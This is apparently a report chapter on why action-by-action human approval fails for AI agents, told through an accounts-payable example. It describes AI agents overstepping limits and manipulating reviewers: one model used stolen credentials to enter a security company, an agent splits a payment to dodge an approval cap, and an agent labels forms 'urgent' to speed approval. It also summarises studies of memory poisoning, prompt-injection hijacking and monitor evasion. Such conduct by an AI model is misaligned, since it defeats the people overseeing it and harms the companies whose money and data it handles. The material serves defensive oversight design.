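An action's effects can quickly spread too far to be corrected, as happened with the package that Mythos 5 published. According to Anthropic, the package registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 systems, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Removing the package prevented further installations but could not undo that intrusion. The security company could change the stolen passwords, but the data had already been read.

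Many approval schemes, including those in the first section, reserve human review for irreversible actions. General tools make this harder, because someone has to know what a script will do before deciding whether its effects are reversible. If they can't tell what the script will do, they may not notice that its effects can't be undone.

Claude Code treats sending code or secrets to an outside party separately from other irreversible harms. Its classifier is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

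### Whether narrower tools solve the problem

Withholding general tools from an agent solves many of the problems they cause. Kaptein and colleagues call a restriction on tools genuine enforcement, since an agent with no means of sending email cannot send any. If the agent has only a short list of tools with fixed effects, the organisation knows every way the agent can act, and a reviewer can usually tell what each request will do. However, the list has to exclude general tools under other names, because a single rule that allows every Python command makes the rest of the list almost irrelevant.

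There is little evidence on how much restricting an agent's access hinders its work. Anthropic describes a closed-off environment as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Irregular argues that some security tests are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic was introducing an alternative to closed-off environments, and Irregular was defending its test methods, so each had a reason to emphasize the drawbacks. Users' broad allow-rules suggest that narrow ones are inconvenient, but users may write broad rules to avoid approval prompts, not because their work needs such wide access.

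Restricting an agent to narrow tools probably limits it less when its work is predictable. A programming agent is much less useful if it cannot run the code it writes. Paying invoices involves the same few operations every day, so a handful of narrow tools may cover nearly all of them.

Even the narrowest payment tool sends money that the company may not get back. Several permitted steps can also still cause harm in combination when each tool is narrow.

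### A payment tool and a code interpreter

The company now gives its accounts-payable assistant a payment tool. The assistant requests "pay invoice 417", and the harness holds the request until the clerk approves it. The screen shows the same details as the old payment form, so the clerk's job hardly changes. The company could also hold approved payments until the end of the day, so that the clerk has a few hours to cancel one.

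A month later the company adds a code interpreter so that the agent can compare suppliers' statements with the ledger. The agent asks to run its "reconcile" script, which marks duplicate invoices as paid. The script treats any two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount as duplicates. One supplier charges the same rent every month, so the script marks eleven genuine bills as paid. The clerk knows about the rent but cannot see the mistake in the request. To find it, the clerk would have to read the code and work out what it does to the current ledger.

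The interpreter might also have access to the bank login that the payment tool uses. A script could then send money directly, without producing a form for the clerk to approve.

| Set-up | Does every payment reach the clerk? | Can the clerk tell what will happen? | Can the company undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool only | Yes | Yes, from the form and the invoice | Until the payment leaves |
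| Interpreter with access to the ledger and the bank | No | Only by studying the script and the data | The ledger from a backup, payments perhaps not |
| Payment tool, plus an interpreter with a copy of the ledger and no network | Yes | Yes, from the form and a list of proposed changes | The copy at any time, payments until they leave |

In the last set-up, the script can change only the copy, and the agent gives the clerk a list of proposed corrections. The eleven rent bills appear on that list, where a clerk who knows the supplier can reject them. Someone has to keep the copy up to date, and the agent can no longer fetch a missing statement from a supplier's website. But the clerk can go back to judging invoices instead of having to learn to read code.

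## Planning: harm that lies in the sequence

The clerk can understand every request the accounts-payable agent makes with its payment tool and copy of the ledger, but may still be unable to tell whether a request is acceptable. An agent that plans chooses steps for what they make possible later. For example, it might open a contract to find a discount date, then hold back one payment so that the account can cover another. Both the reason for a step and the harm can lie elsewhere in the sequence, which breaks the assumption of locality.

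### A read and an email, and twelve payments

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a customer database and later emails someone outside the company. Both actions are part of its job. If the email draws on the records, though, private data has left the company. A filter can catch a social security number in the email, but a paragraph summarising a confidential deal may contain nothing it would recognise. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know what the agent read earlier.

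In the other case, the company now lets its accounts-payable agent plan a month of payments. To save the clerk's time, the company also changes the rule so that only payments of 1,000 or more need the clerk's approval. A supplier sends an invoice for 10,800, and the agent pays it in twelve instalments of 900. Each instalment is below the limit, so the agent pays the full 10,800 without approval.

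The agent could split the payment without intending to deceive anyone. If the harness refused a single payment of 10,800 and cited the limit, smaller payments would be an obvious way to finish the task. A blog post from the research and advisory firm Forrester, *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, describes an agent that has to pay $5,000 under a $1,000 transaction cap and makes five transfers of $1,000. Both cases are thought experiments, so they don't show how often agents split payments.

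Exposure fails here too, because the instalments never reach the clerk. Even if they did, a form for 900 to a regular supplier would look the same whether it paid for a delivery or for a twelfth of a large invoice. The clerk could object only if the screen also showed the invoice total or the earlier instalments.

### A policy that includes the trajectory

Kaptein and colleagues express the missing information as a formula. For them, a policy is a function with four inputs:

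π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity and what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the trajectory so far, and s is the proposed action with its details. Σ is the organisation's state, meaning facts that no single agent's trajectory contains, such as which other agents have opened confidential files. The result is the probability that taking this action now would violate the policy. The same inputs always give the same probability, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

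For the database case, they propose that the system rate the sensitivity of each read and remember the highest rating so far. It then scores any outside email by dividing that rating by the top of the scale. On a 10-point scale, an email scores 0.1 if the agent has read only a price list rated 1, but the same email scores 0.8 if the agent has also read customer records rated 8. The organisation decides which scores should pause the agent or block the action.

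If several policies apply, the system subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results and subtracts the product from 1. Scores of 0.2 and 0.5 combine to 0.6. This gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the policies fail independently. Two policies that react to the same customer record would count the same danger twice. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can add up and block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

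Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It gives 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, regardless of the trajectory, the details of the action or the state of the organisation. An agent with permission to read the database and to send email scores 0 on both steps, in either order. The 1,000 limit also considers the amount, but it still ignores the trajectory.

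The paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine serves as the paper's example. The engine's scores are severity ratings because the data needed to turn them into real probabilities does not yet exist. The framework therefore helps specify what information a policy needs, but it provides no evidence about how much harm such policies prevent. The weakness of rules that use only the action is easier to establish because it follows from a short proof.

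### Why a rule that uses only the action must err

Suppose an action is acceptable after one history of events and unacceptable after another. A rule whose only input is the action gives the same result in both cases, so it must either allow the action when it is unacceptable or block it when it is acceptable.

In the payment case, *a* is "pay 900 to this supplier", *h* is a month with no earlier payments and *h′* is a month with eleven instalments of the same invoice. Making the rule random doesn't help. If it allows *a* with probability *p*, it wrongly allows the payment with probability *p* after *h′* and wrongly blocks it with probability 1 − *p* after *h*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

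The proof holds no matter who or what applies the rule, even a tireless expert or the most capable model, as long as they see only the request.

But the proof applies only to actions whose acceptability depends on what came before, and it doesn't show how common those actions are. Sending a password to a stranger is wrong whatever came before, so a rule for single actions can block it without error. An organisation can also choose which error to accept. It could block all outside email from agents that can read customer records, even though some legitimate messages won't go out.

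A reviewer may also have access to the history. If the payment form lists the eleven earlier instalments, the clerk has different information in the two months, so the proof no longer applies.

Even with a full log of earlier steps, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved about a third of the unsafe requests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that reviews requests in place of people. It gathers evidence about a proposed tool call and checks the call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The result may depend on earlier actions, on what the user has seen or on whether the agent has already tried the same operation.

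### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked what a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before a forbidden one. The monitor has the full history of the current run, but no information about future steps or other runs the program might have produced.

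Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if we can judge each run by itself and every violation happens at a definite step, after which nothing can make the run acceptable again.

One of his examples is almost the same as the database case. The policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read", where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently to "file read", and it then halts the program if it tries to send a message. The monitor needs only one bit of memory to do this. A policy can therefore depend on the trajectory and still be easy to enforce. Basin et al. (2012) also classify history-based access control as enforceable.

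This version of the rule is far too strict in practice, because an accounts agent that had read one invoice could never email a supplier again. Grading reads by sensitivity is one way to soften it. Schneider adds that the definition of "send" must include every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Listing every way that an agent with a code interpreter and network access could send something would be very hard.

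Some reasonable payment policies are not safety properties, such as "the agent eventually pays every invoice". An unpaid invoice never violates this policy at a definite moment, because the agent might still pay it tomorrow. A thirty-day deadline turns the policy into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it. As Schneider notes about limits on waiting times, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. The monitor can block wrong payments, but that doesn't make the agent send the right one by the deadline.

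### Harm that no single run reveals

Other policies cannot be checked one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give a theory of them in *Hyperproperties*, where the record of one run is called a trace. An ordinary policy, or *trace property*, is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the traces the system can produce, taken together. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

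A more important example for agents is *noninterference*, which requires that confidential information have no effect on what outsiders observe. Suppose the accounts-payable agent may base payment dates only on due date and discount, but can also read a file of suppliers who have complained about the company to a regulator. It pays one of these suppliers on day thirty, the last day allowed. Nothing in the trajectory is wrong, since the agent pays many suppliers on day thirty.

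Whether this breaks the policy depends on what the agent would have done without the complaint. If it would have paid on day ten, the complaint delayed the payment and the company is in effect punishing the supplier. To find out, someone has to compare two runs that differ only in whether the supplier complained.

Clarkson and Schneider call a policy *k-safety* if *k* traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation. An ordinary safety property needs one trace, and the payment-date policy needs two. In another of their examples, a secret is split into *k* parts, and a system must never reveal all of them, even across separate runs. This policy is easier to enforce because the runs that revealed the secret all took place, so a monitor that keeps records between runs could have counted the parts. With payment dates, the second run usually never happened, so someone has to carry it out deliberately.

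Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violations of this type. The violation is a difference between two runs that each comply on their own, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run will flag neither. To detect these violations, a company can accept false alarms, compare runs as they happen or test the agent offline with staged cases. It can also prevent the problem by withholding the complaints file when the agent chooses the dates.

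The researchers also tested nine language models as reviewers of a scheduling assistant. The assistant could see why a time slot was busy, but it was supposed to choose slots based only on whether they were free. It offered slot 10 when the busy slot held an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it held a confidential interview. When the models reviewed one action at a time, eight approved every action in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 trials, compared with 1 of 30 harmless control runs. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times.

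The models failed on single actions by design, because they lacked the information they needed. The results for the pairs are more useful because they show that most models can spot the difference when they have both runs. But the researchers constructed these runs themselves. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant in 80 episodes, it never leaked the reason, which puts its leak rate on that task below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Real agents also vary from run to run, so two answers may differ by chance. A tester would need many runs with the confidential fact and many without it.

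### Giving the rule a memory

The twelve payments are easier to detect because they all actually happen. This suggests a simple reply to the locality argument: the rule only needs to take past payments into account. The company could replace its limit per payment with a limit on the monthly total for each supplier, and let the agent pay by itself as long as that total stays below 1,000. The first payment of 900 would go through, but the second would bring the total to 1,800, so it would wait for the clerk.

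This works because the rule now uses the total as well as the action, so it can distinguish an empty month from one with eleven instalments. But the earlier proof still applies to any two histories with the same total. If the supplier is a landlord who rents the company two offices at 900 each, the second rent payment also brings the total to 1,800, and the rule holds a legitimate payment. Memory fixes the locality problem only if what it stores distinguishes acceptable histories from unacceptable ones.

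*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a check before each action can enforce limits on running totals. In Ray's example, a payments assistant has a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The check tracks each recipient's total for the day and allows a transfer only if the new total would stay within the cap. No total exceeds the cap, and the check never blocks a sequence of transfers that respects it. This holds only if a trusted clock supplies the date and the check has correct facts. The assistant must also never email personal information to unapproved recipients, but the guarantee for this rule is weaker because a fallible model decides what counts as personal information.

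Memory can also make the rules harder to analyse. Someone writing a set of rules may want to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray shows that a program can always answer this if the counters only go up, the rules compare each one with a fixed limit, and some other restrictions hold. If a rule set can use two counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, no program can answer it in every case. A total that subtracts refunds can go down, so Ray's guarantee doesn't cover it, although the check before each payment can still work.

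Pandey and colleagues compared two guards on a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure overall. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked each action against the agent's stated purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20. With a guard that kept a running total of what had been disclosed, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

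The zero is unsurprising because the guard enforced the same limit that defined failure. The 20 is better evidence, since it shows that checking each action's purpose made little or no difference. Another model, Gemma-4, stayed within the limit in every run even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

### Where running totals fail

A block can also change what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks from a benchmark in which hostile text tries to hijack an agent, first without a guard and then with each of two guards. The lighter guard prevented 29 hijackings that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was on. The net improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance. An agent that reaches its spending limit for a supplier may similarly try one of several other ways to pay.

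One way is to use more than one account. Ray's counter identifies a recipient by the name in the transfer, so if the ledger lists a supplier's three bank accounts as three payees, the agent can send 900 to each and no total exceeds 900. The company could link the accounts and keep one total per supplier, but someone has to maintain the links, and the supplier may open a new account or bill through a subsidiary. The agent's trajectory may not show who owns an account.

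Because a monthly total resets, the agent could also pay one instalment a month and clear the invoice within a year. Forrester describes a rule that ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice. This stops the second instalment whenever it comes, and it allows both office rents if they have separate invoices. But it also blocks part-payments that the company has agreed to, and it does not catch a supplier who sends twelve invoices for 900.

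If several agents make payments, they need to share one total, because twelve agents with separate totals could each pay 900 towards the same invoice. In Forrester's example, five agents each keep to a limit of one message per customer per day, and the customer receives five messages. In Kaptein and colleagues' formula, Σ is meant to hold shared facts like these.

Sharing a total creates a timing problem. Two agents might both read a total of zero, both get permission and together pay 1,800. The harness can prevent this by reserving the amount before it releases a payment, but the agents may then have to wait for each other. Kyvvu's engine doesn't update the shared state for all agents at once, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that it may miss violations when many agents run together. A shared total also doesn't help with confidential information that one agent passes to another.

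The most serious limit is harm that nobody specified. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce any policy that names a set of harmful actions. But someone has to name those actions first, as the company did when it thought of payment splitting and kept a total for each supplier.

Suppose the agent finds that many suppliers offer a discount for early payment, so it pays all the small open invoices on the first of the month. Every payment is genuine, every supplier's total is below 1,000 and the discounts save money. On the fifth, the account can't cover the staff's wages. A minimum balance would have prevented this, but nobody had thought to set one. A person who read the whole month's plan might have noticed the problem, which no single payment would have revealed.

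Broad limits help here because they don't require anyone to foresee the specific harm. A daily cap on all unapproved payments limits the loss whatever causes it. Kaptein and colleagues include a similar rule whose score rises with each step an agent takes. These limits also interrupt legitimate work on busy days, so a company can't set them very low.

Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan around the policies. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores might learn to keep each step's score low while still reaching a forbidden result. They suggest simulating the next few steps before allowing the current one, but leave open whether this can be made reliable.

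### The limits side by side

The table shows what each rule does if a single agent tries to send all twelve instalments to one account on the same day.

| What the agent may pay without approval | Paid before the clerk is asked | How the rest could still get through | Legitimate payments held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment below 1,000 | 10,800 | It already has | None below 1,000 |
| A monthly total below 1,000 per supplier | 900 | One instalment a month, or several accounts | A second rent of 900 |
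| One payment below 1,000 per invoice | 900 | Twelve invoices for 900 | Agreed part-payments |
| A daily total below 5,000 for all suppliers and agents | 4,500 | Instalments over three days | Ordinary payments on a busy day |

The company can combine the last three rules, since each covers some of the gaps in the others. The second instalment then goes to the clerk, but the clerk has no reason to refuse it if the form shows only "900" and the supplier's name. The clerk also needs to see the invoice for 10,800 and the 900 already paid against it.

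## Memory: actions caused by earlier sessions

The clerk can judge a second instalment once the form lists the first, because both payments belong to the same stretch of work. But an agent with persistent memory stores information in one session and uses it in later ones, so it can act on something it read months ago. A full log of today's session would not contain the cause of that action.

Suppose the company lets its accounts-payable agent keep notes. In March the agent reads an email that appears to come from a supplier and announces a new bank account. It saves the account number under the heading "supplier's new bank details confirmed", although nobody has confirmed them. In June the supplier sends a genuine invoice for 4,200. The invoice doesn't include bank details, so the agent uses the account number from its note. The clerk sees a familiar supplier, a matching purchase order and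 the right amount, and approves the payment, which goes to whoever wrote the email.

A reviewer in March would have seen only a note, which moved no money. The June reviewer sees a normal payment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point.

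### What persists and who can change it

People use "memory" for several things that differ in how long they last and who can alter them.

| Kind | After the session | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The context of one session | Disappears, unless something saves part of it | The user, and anyone whose text the agent reads |
| A searchable store of documents | Stays | Anyone who can get a document filed there, such as a supplier who sends invoices |
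| Notes the agent keeps for itself | Stay | The agent or a separate program and, indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Saved instructions and skills (reusable procedures) | Stay, and may apply to every task | The operator, and the agent if it may revise them |

Users can influence an agent's files without being able to edit them, which is easy to overlook. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a personal assistant whose users could only make requests and give feedback. They could not edit the agent's instructions, memory or skills, but the agent rewrote its own files in response to what they said.

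*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) explains that two common designs for saving notes also give a reviewer different chances to step in. In one, the model requests each write through a memory tool, so the harness could hold the request for approval. In the other, a separate program selects what to save from the conversation, sometimes after the session has ended. The agent then makes no request for a reviewer to refuse, so the exposure assumption fails unless the company also puts a check on that program.

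### How a note gains authority

The March note made an outsider's statement look like the company's own knowledge. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*, in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the record of who made it, and therefore of what it may be used for. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" reads the same whether the user or a third party said it, but only the user's own statement should change the user's profile.

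They built 350 pairs of conversations to measure this. In each pair, the user states a fact or instruction in one conversation, while in the other it comes only from another source, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. A later task depends on it, and the agent should act on it only if the user stated it.

The researchers combined seven ways of writing notes with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the error occurred in 17.8% of the unauthorised cases. Much of the apparent safety in the rest came from the system dropping the claim, which happened in 74% of the unauthorised cases.

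When the researchers gave models a note with no source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of unauthorised cases and the required action in 49.4% of authorised ones. The two rates had to be close because the note was the same in both cases, but they show how readily models act on a note with no source.

### A false entry that becomes a fact

A planted entry can do harm only if the system saves it, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested each of these steps on six models, using false notes hidden in ordinary documents such as news articles and legal filings.

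Models used their own memory tool to save between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of the notes meant to change an agent's actions. The researchers then placed false notes among genuine ones and started new sessions. A separate model that selected relevant notes retrieved the false one in 94% to 98% of related tasks, but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When given the false note, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks.

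In related tasks, between 3% and 66% of attempts succeeded across the whole chain. Most of that spread comes from the first stage, saving the false note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved one, but still acted on 60% of those it was given. The researchers had searched for wording that worked well. A cruder attack from earlier work got between 0% and 59.5% of its notes saved, depending on the model.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed one planted instruction through long series of tasks, with five memory systems. In their example, which is close to the accounts-payable case, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice, but with memory it might forward every later one. In series of similar tasks, a plain version of the attack changed at least one later session in 14.5%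 to 45.7% of series, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the wording to each system, the range was 30.1% to 71%.

Planted entries can also multiply. When an agent acts on one, it may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the instruction. With the plain attack, 18% to 40% of the sessions in which the planted content came back included such later copies. Someone who deletes the March note may therefore leave behind an April note that reads "paid to the new account as usual".

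Existing memories offer some protection. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about fifty ordinary conversations, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in one system the instruction still took effect at least once in 45% of the series. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a Llama model saved nearly every planted entry but seldom followed one when it retrieved three entries at a time. It followed them more often when it retrieved ten.

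Ordinary testing gives little warning that an agent is vulnerable to corrupted memories. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents that were right on 91% to 97% of tasks when their memories were clean. Corrupted entries shifted 55% to 67% of their answers towards the attacker's target.

### An instruction that outlives its purpose

A note can also be true when the agent saves it but wrong when the agent uses it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held the old and new versions, and the question asked for the current one. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Both versions name the athlete, so they match the question about equally well.

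Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of queries with the current answer ranked first from 46% to 92.5%. Overwriting the old version raised it to 97.2% when every statement used the full name. When later statements used a short form, overwriting scored only 16.9%, because it could no longer match statements about the same fact. Company names vary in this way between contracts, invoices and emails.

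A change can make a stored memory obsolete without anyone correcting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found in 400 scenarios that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. For example, if another firm takes over a supplier, a note about the supplier's early-payment discount may be out of date even if nobody has mentioned the discount.

Old instructions are probably harder to handle than old facts. Suppose the purchasing system fails for a week, and a manager tells the agent to pay one supplier without waiting for purchase orders. The agent saves the instruction. When the system comes back, nobody cancels the instruction, so a search of the agent's memory has no newer entry to return instead. Murshed's facts had all been replaced by newer ones, so his results are little evidence about instructions that should have ended without a replacement.

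### A gradual change with no attacker

The third mechanism does not require a false or outdated memory entry. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent complete three rounds of ordinary coding tasks and condense its experience into written strategies. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with the strategies in its context, although the model had not changed. The result comes from one agent using a 2025 model, so the size of the drop may differ in current systems.

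They also describe how a change like this can build up in a customer-service agent that keeps records of past cases and their ratings. Cases with refunds tend to have good ratings, so the agent begins to offer refunds that nobody has requested, though it may be authorized to make each one.

Das and colleagues tested newer models on 48 series of tasks, comparing agents that could revise their own files with otherwise identical agents that could not. The self-revising agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also failed safety tests with every model and every kind of file, and the researchers traced these failures to earlier revisions. The other agents passed these tests partly because the researchers looked for tests that only the self-revising agents failed. The study shows that such failures happen without an attacker, but it does not measure how often they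 happen in daily use.

A person who approves actions one at a time has no obvious point at which to object to gradual change. The accounts-payable agent might learn that the clerk approves payments faster when the form says "urgent", and use the word a little more each week. Each form is defensible on its own, but by autumn the clerk can no longer use the label to tell which payments are urgent. This drift is also a legal problem, because an assessment of the agent in March may not describe its behaviour in June.

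### "Do not ask again"

A standing approval is also a form of persistent memory. When a person tells a system to stop asking, the harness stores that decision and applies it to later requests. The stored rule covers every request that fits its description, including ones the person did not imagine when judging the first.

Suppose the clerk, after approving the same supplier's small invoices for months, clicks "do not ask again for this supplier below 1,000". The clerk meant payments to the account the company had always used, but the rule stores only the supplier's name and the limit. When the March note redirects the supplier's payments to a different account, an invoice for 860 still fits the rule, so the agent pays it without review. This takes both the note and the rule, because the note changes the account and the rule lets the payment skip approval.

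Authority weakens here much as it does with notes. The payment traces back to a person entitled to approve it, but that person never approved this account. Das and colleagues test for several failures, including this one, in which an agent carries permissions or rules into a setting where they no longer apply.

Standing approvals are safer when they specify every detail the person relied on. A bank's standing order specifies an account and an amount, and a new account requires a new order. The clerk's rule could likewise require the agent to ask again whenever the account differs from the one on the approved form. Many allow-rules for programming agents are far too broad to include such limits. But narrower rules bring back some of the prompts the clerk was trying to avoid.

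### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to deal with lost authority is to record where each entry came from. In Zhan and colleagues' full test, a model traced each note to its source and attached a label showing what the note could authorise. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the agent completed about 40% of the authorised tasks with or without labels. Mentioning the source in the note's wording worked much less well, and models still took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases.

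The test policy let nothing that came through a tool authorise a protected action, so even a genuine change of bank details would have to wait for a person. The labels also record only who made a claim, not whether it is true. If the clerk believes the fraudulent email and tells the agent to update the account, the note correctly carries the clerk's authority, but the money still goes to the wrong place.

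Expiry dates limit how long an error can last. A sixty-day limit would have removed the March note before June, but not before a payment in April. It would also have removed correct notes, which someone would have to confirm again. Waiting for old entries to lose influence is less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' longer series, the planted instruction's influence faded over time in four memory systems, but in the fifth it still affected about 15% of tasks more than thirty sessions later. Preferring the newest entry can help a fraudster, because the false account is newer than the true one.

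A company can also review what the agent writes to memory. This is still action-level oversight, since saving a note is an action and each write gets its own decision. It therefore has the same locality weakness. A careful reviewer might have asked who had confirmed the bank details. But a note that a supplier gives a discount for early payment is true and harmless in itself, and nobody reading it would foresee that the agent might spend the wage money on early payments. Yang and colleagues report in *MemPoison* that filters also admit entries that do harm only when a later session retrieves them together.

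Reviewing memory writes also takes time. Zhan and colleagues' system wrote 4,453 notes from 700 conversations, or about six per conversation. At that rate, thirty invoices a day would give the clerk about 190 notes to read. The company could send the clerk only the notes that affect where money goes or what needs approval, if those notes can be identified reliably. Telling the model not to save instructions from outside documents takes less effort, but it doesn't work consistently. In one of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a carefully tuned warning cut the share of false notes that Kimi-K2.6 saved to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% once the attack was adapted to the warning.

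It may be more useful to show the note when the agent relies on it. If the June form showed "account taken from a note of 12 March, source: outside email", the clerk would have a reason to phone the supplier. This works for a payment that depends on one or two notes, but it does little about gradual change, where hundreds of entries may each have contributed slightly.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that removing an agent's accumulated memory substantially reduced unsafe outcomes. In Zhan and colleagues' test, agents without memory took no forbidden actions but completed none of the authorised tasks. This result overstates how much agents usually lose without memory, because the researchers designed every task to depend on a remembered detail.

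The accounts-payable agent needs less memory than that. The company can keep bank details in a supplier record that the agent can read but not change, and have a named employee phone the supplier before altering an entry. The agent could then start each month without notes of its own, but someone would have to remind it every time that the landlord's two bills for 900 are for different offices.

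## Delegation: authority passed from agent to agent

The reminder about the landlord's two bills comes from an employee who is entitled to give it. If the accounts-payable agent hands the rent payments to a second agent, the second agent gets the reminder from a program, mixed with the program's own text. A reviewer then has to work out which parts of the message a person ordered. Action-level oversight depends on tracing every action back to someone who was entitled to order it and did.

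Delegation means handing over a task with some authority to act. A person delegates to an agent, which may then act as an orchestrator and divide the task among subagents. The main risk when a person delegates is that the agent does something the person did not want, and further delegation by the agent adds the risk that none of the subagents can tell what the person wanted.

### From a person to an agent

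Economists study delegation between people as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a business owner, asks an agent, such as a bookkeeper, to act for them. The bookkeeper knows things about the accounts that the owner doesn't (hidden information), decides many details alone (discretion), and may want to please a supplier who gives generous gifts (divided loyalty). Owners respond by tying pay to results, checking the books, and dismissing or suing a bookkeeper who cheats.

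Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, applies this theory to AI agents in his 2025 article *Governing AI Agents*. He finds the same three problems, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work as well when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts faster, and in more places, than a person could.

The accounts-payable agent has all three problems. It has read hundreds of invoices that the manager has not. The instruction "Pay the March invoices" lets it choose the order and the dates. It works for the company, but another firm trained its model, and its context is full of emails from suppliers who want to be paid.

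The analogy fails in several places, though. A bookkeeper wants a salary and fears dismissal, so the owner can influence the bookkeeper's behaviour with rewards and penalties. An AI agent draws no salary and pays no fines. Rewards do shape it during training, but the developer sets those, not the company that uses the agent. A supplier who wants to turn a bookkeeper against the owner has to offer something worth having, whereas a sentence in an email may be enough to redirect an AI agent. Ten agents running the same model may also all make the same mistake, which is less likely with ten different bookkeepers.

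The company can record everything the AI agent does and rerun the same task with different evidence, which is one advantage no employer has with a bookkeeper.

### How an instruction becomes an authorisation

Suppose the company divides the work between an orchestrator and three subagents. One writes to suppliers, one compares statements with the ledger, and one makes payments. A manager asks the orchestrator to settle an overdue account with a supplier.

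1. The orchestrator reads an email in which the supplier demands a late fee of 600, and treats the fee as part of settling the account.
2. It writes to the payment subagent, "Pay this supplier the late fee of 600."
3. The harness starts the subagent with this text in the place where a user's request normally goes.
4. The subagent requests a payment of 600, which is too small to need the clerk's approval.
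5. An automated reviewer compares the payment with the request, finds that they match, and allows it.

Nobody at the company agreed to the fee. If the orchestrator had requested the payment directly, the reviewer would have compared it with the manager's instructions, which don't mention a fee. Anthropic tells the classifier in Claude Code to treat anything an agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction is treated as the user's message, so the payment counts as authorised under the same rule.

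A longer chain adds more chances for this to happen. "Settle the account" might become "pay the balance and any charges", and then "pay 600". Each instruction is a fair reading of the previous one, but the manager might not recognise the last one as what they asked for.

### Checks when work goes out and comes back

Anthropic addresses this by running the classifier at both ends of a handover. When the orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier still has the user's own request as input and can block the delegation. In the example, it could compare the manager's instruction with the proposed late fee, so it would have a good chance of detecting that the orchestrator had added the fee.

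This check can miss the problem if the task is too general. "Settle everything outstanding with this supplier" could pass because it is close to what the manager said. If the subagent then finds the email and decides to pay the fee, its reviewer compares the payment with "everything outstanding", which seems to cover it.

In its March design, the classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it also can't determine whether a bank account named in an instruction came from the supplier record or from a stranger's email. It still has to assess how much the user's words authorise, and its errors usually occur in that assessment.

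The check on return is for subagents that were harmless at the start but came under the control of hostile text along the way. Before the orchestrator receives the results, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, which could help it recognise a harmful sequence of actions. But by then the actions have taken effect, and if the classifier flags a problem, the harness only attaches a warning to the results. The orchestrator, which is also a language model, decides how to respond to the warning.

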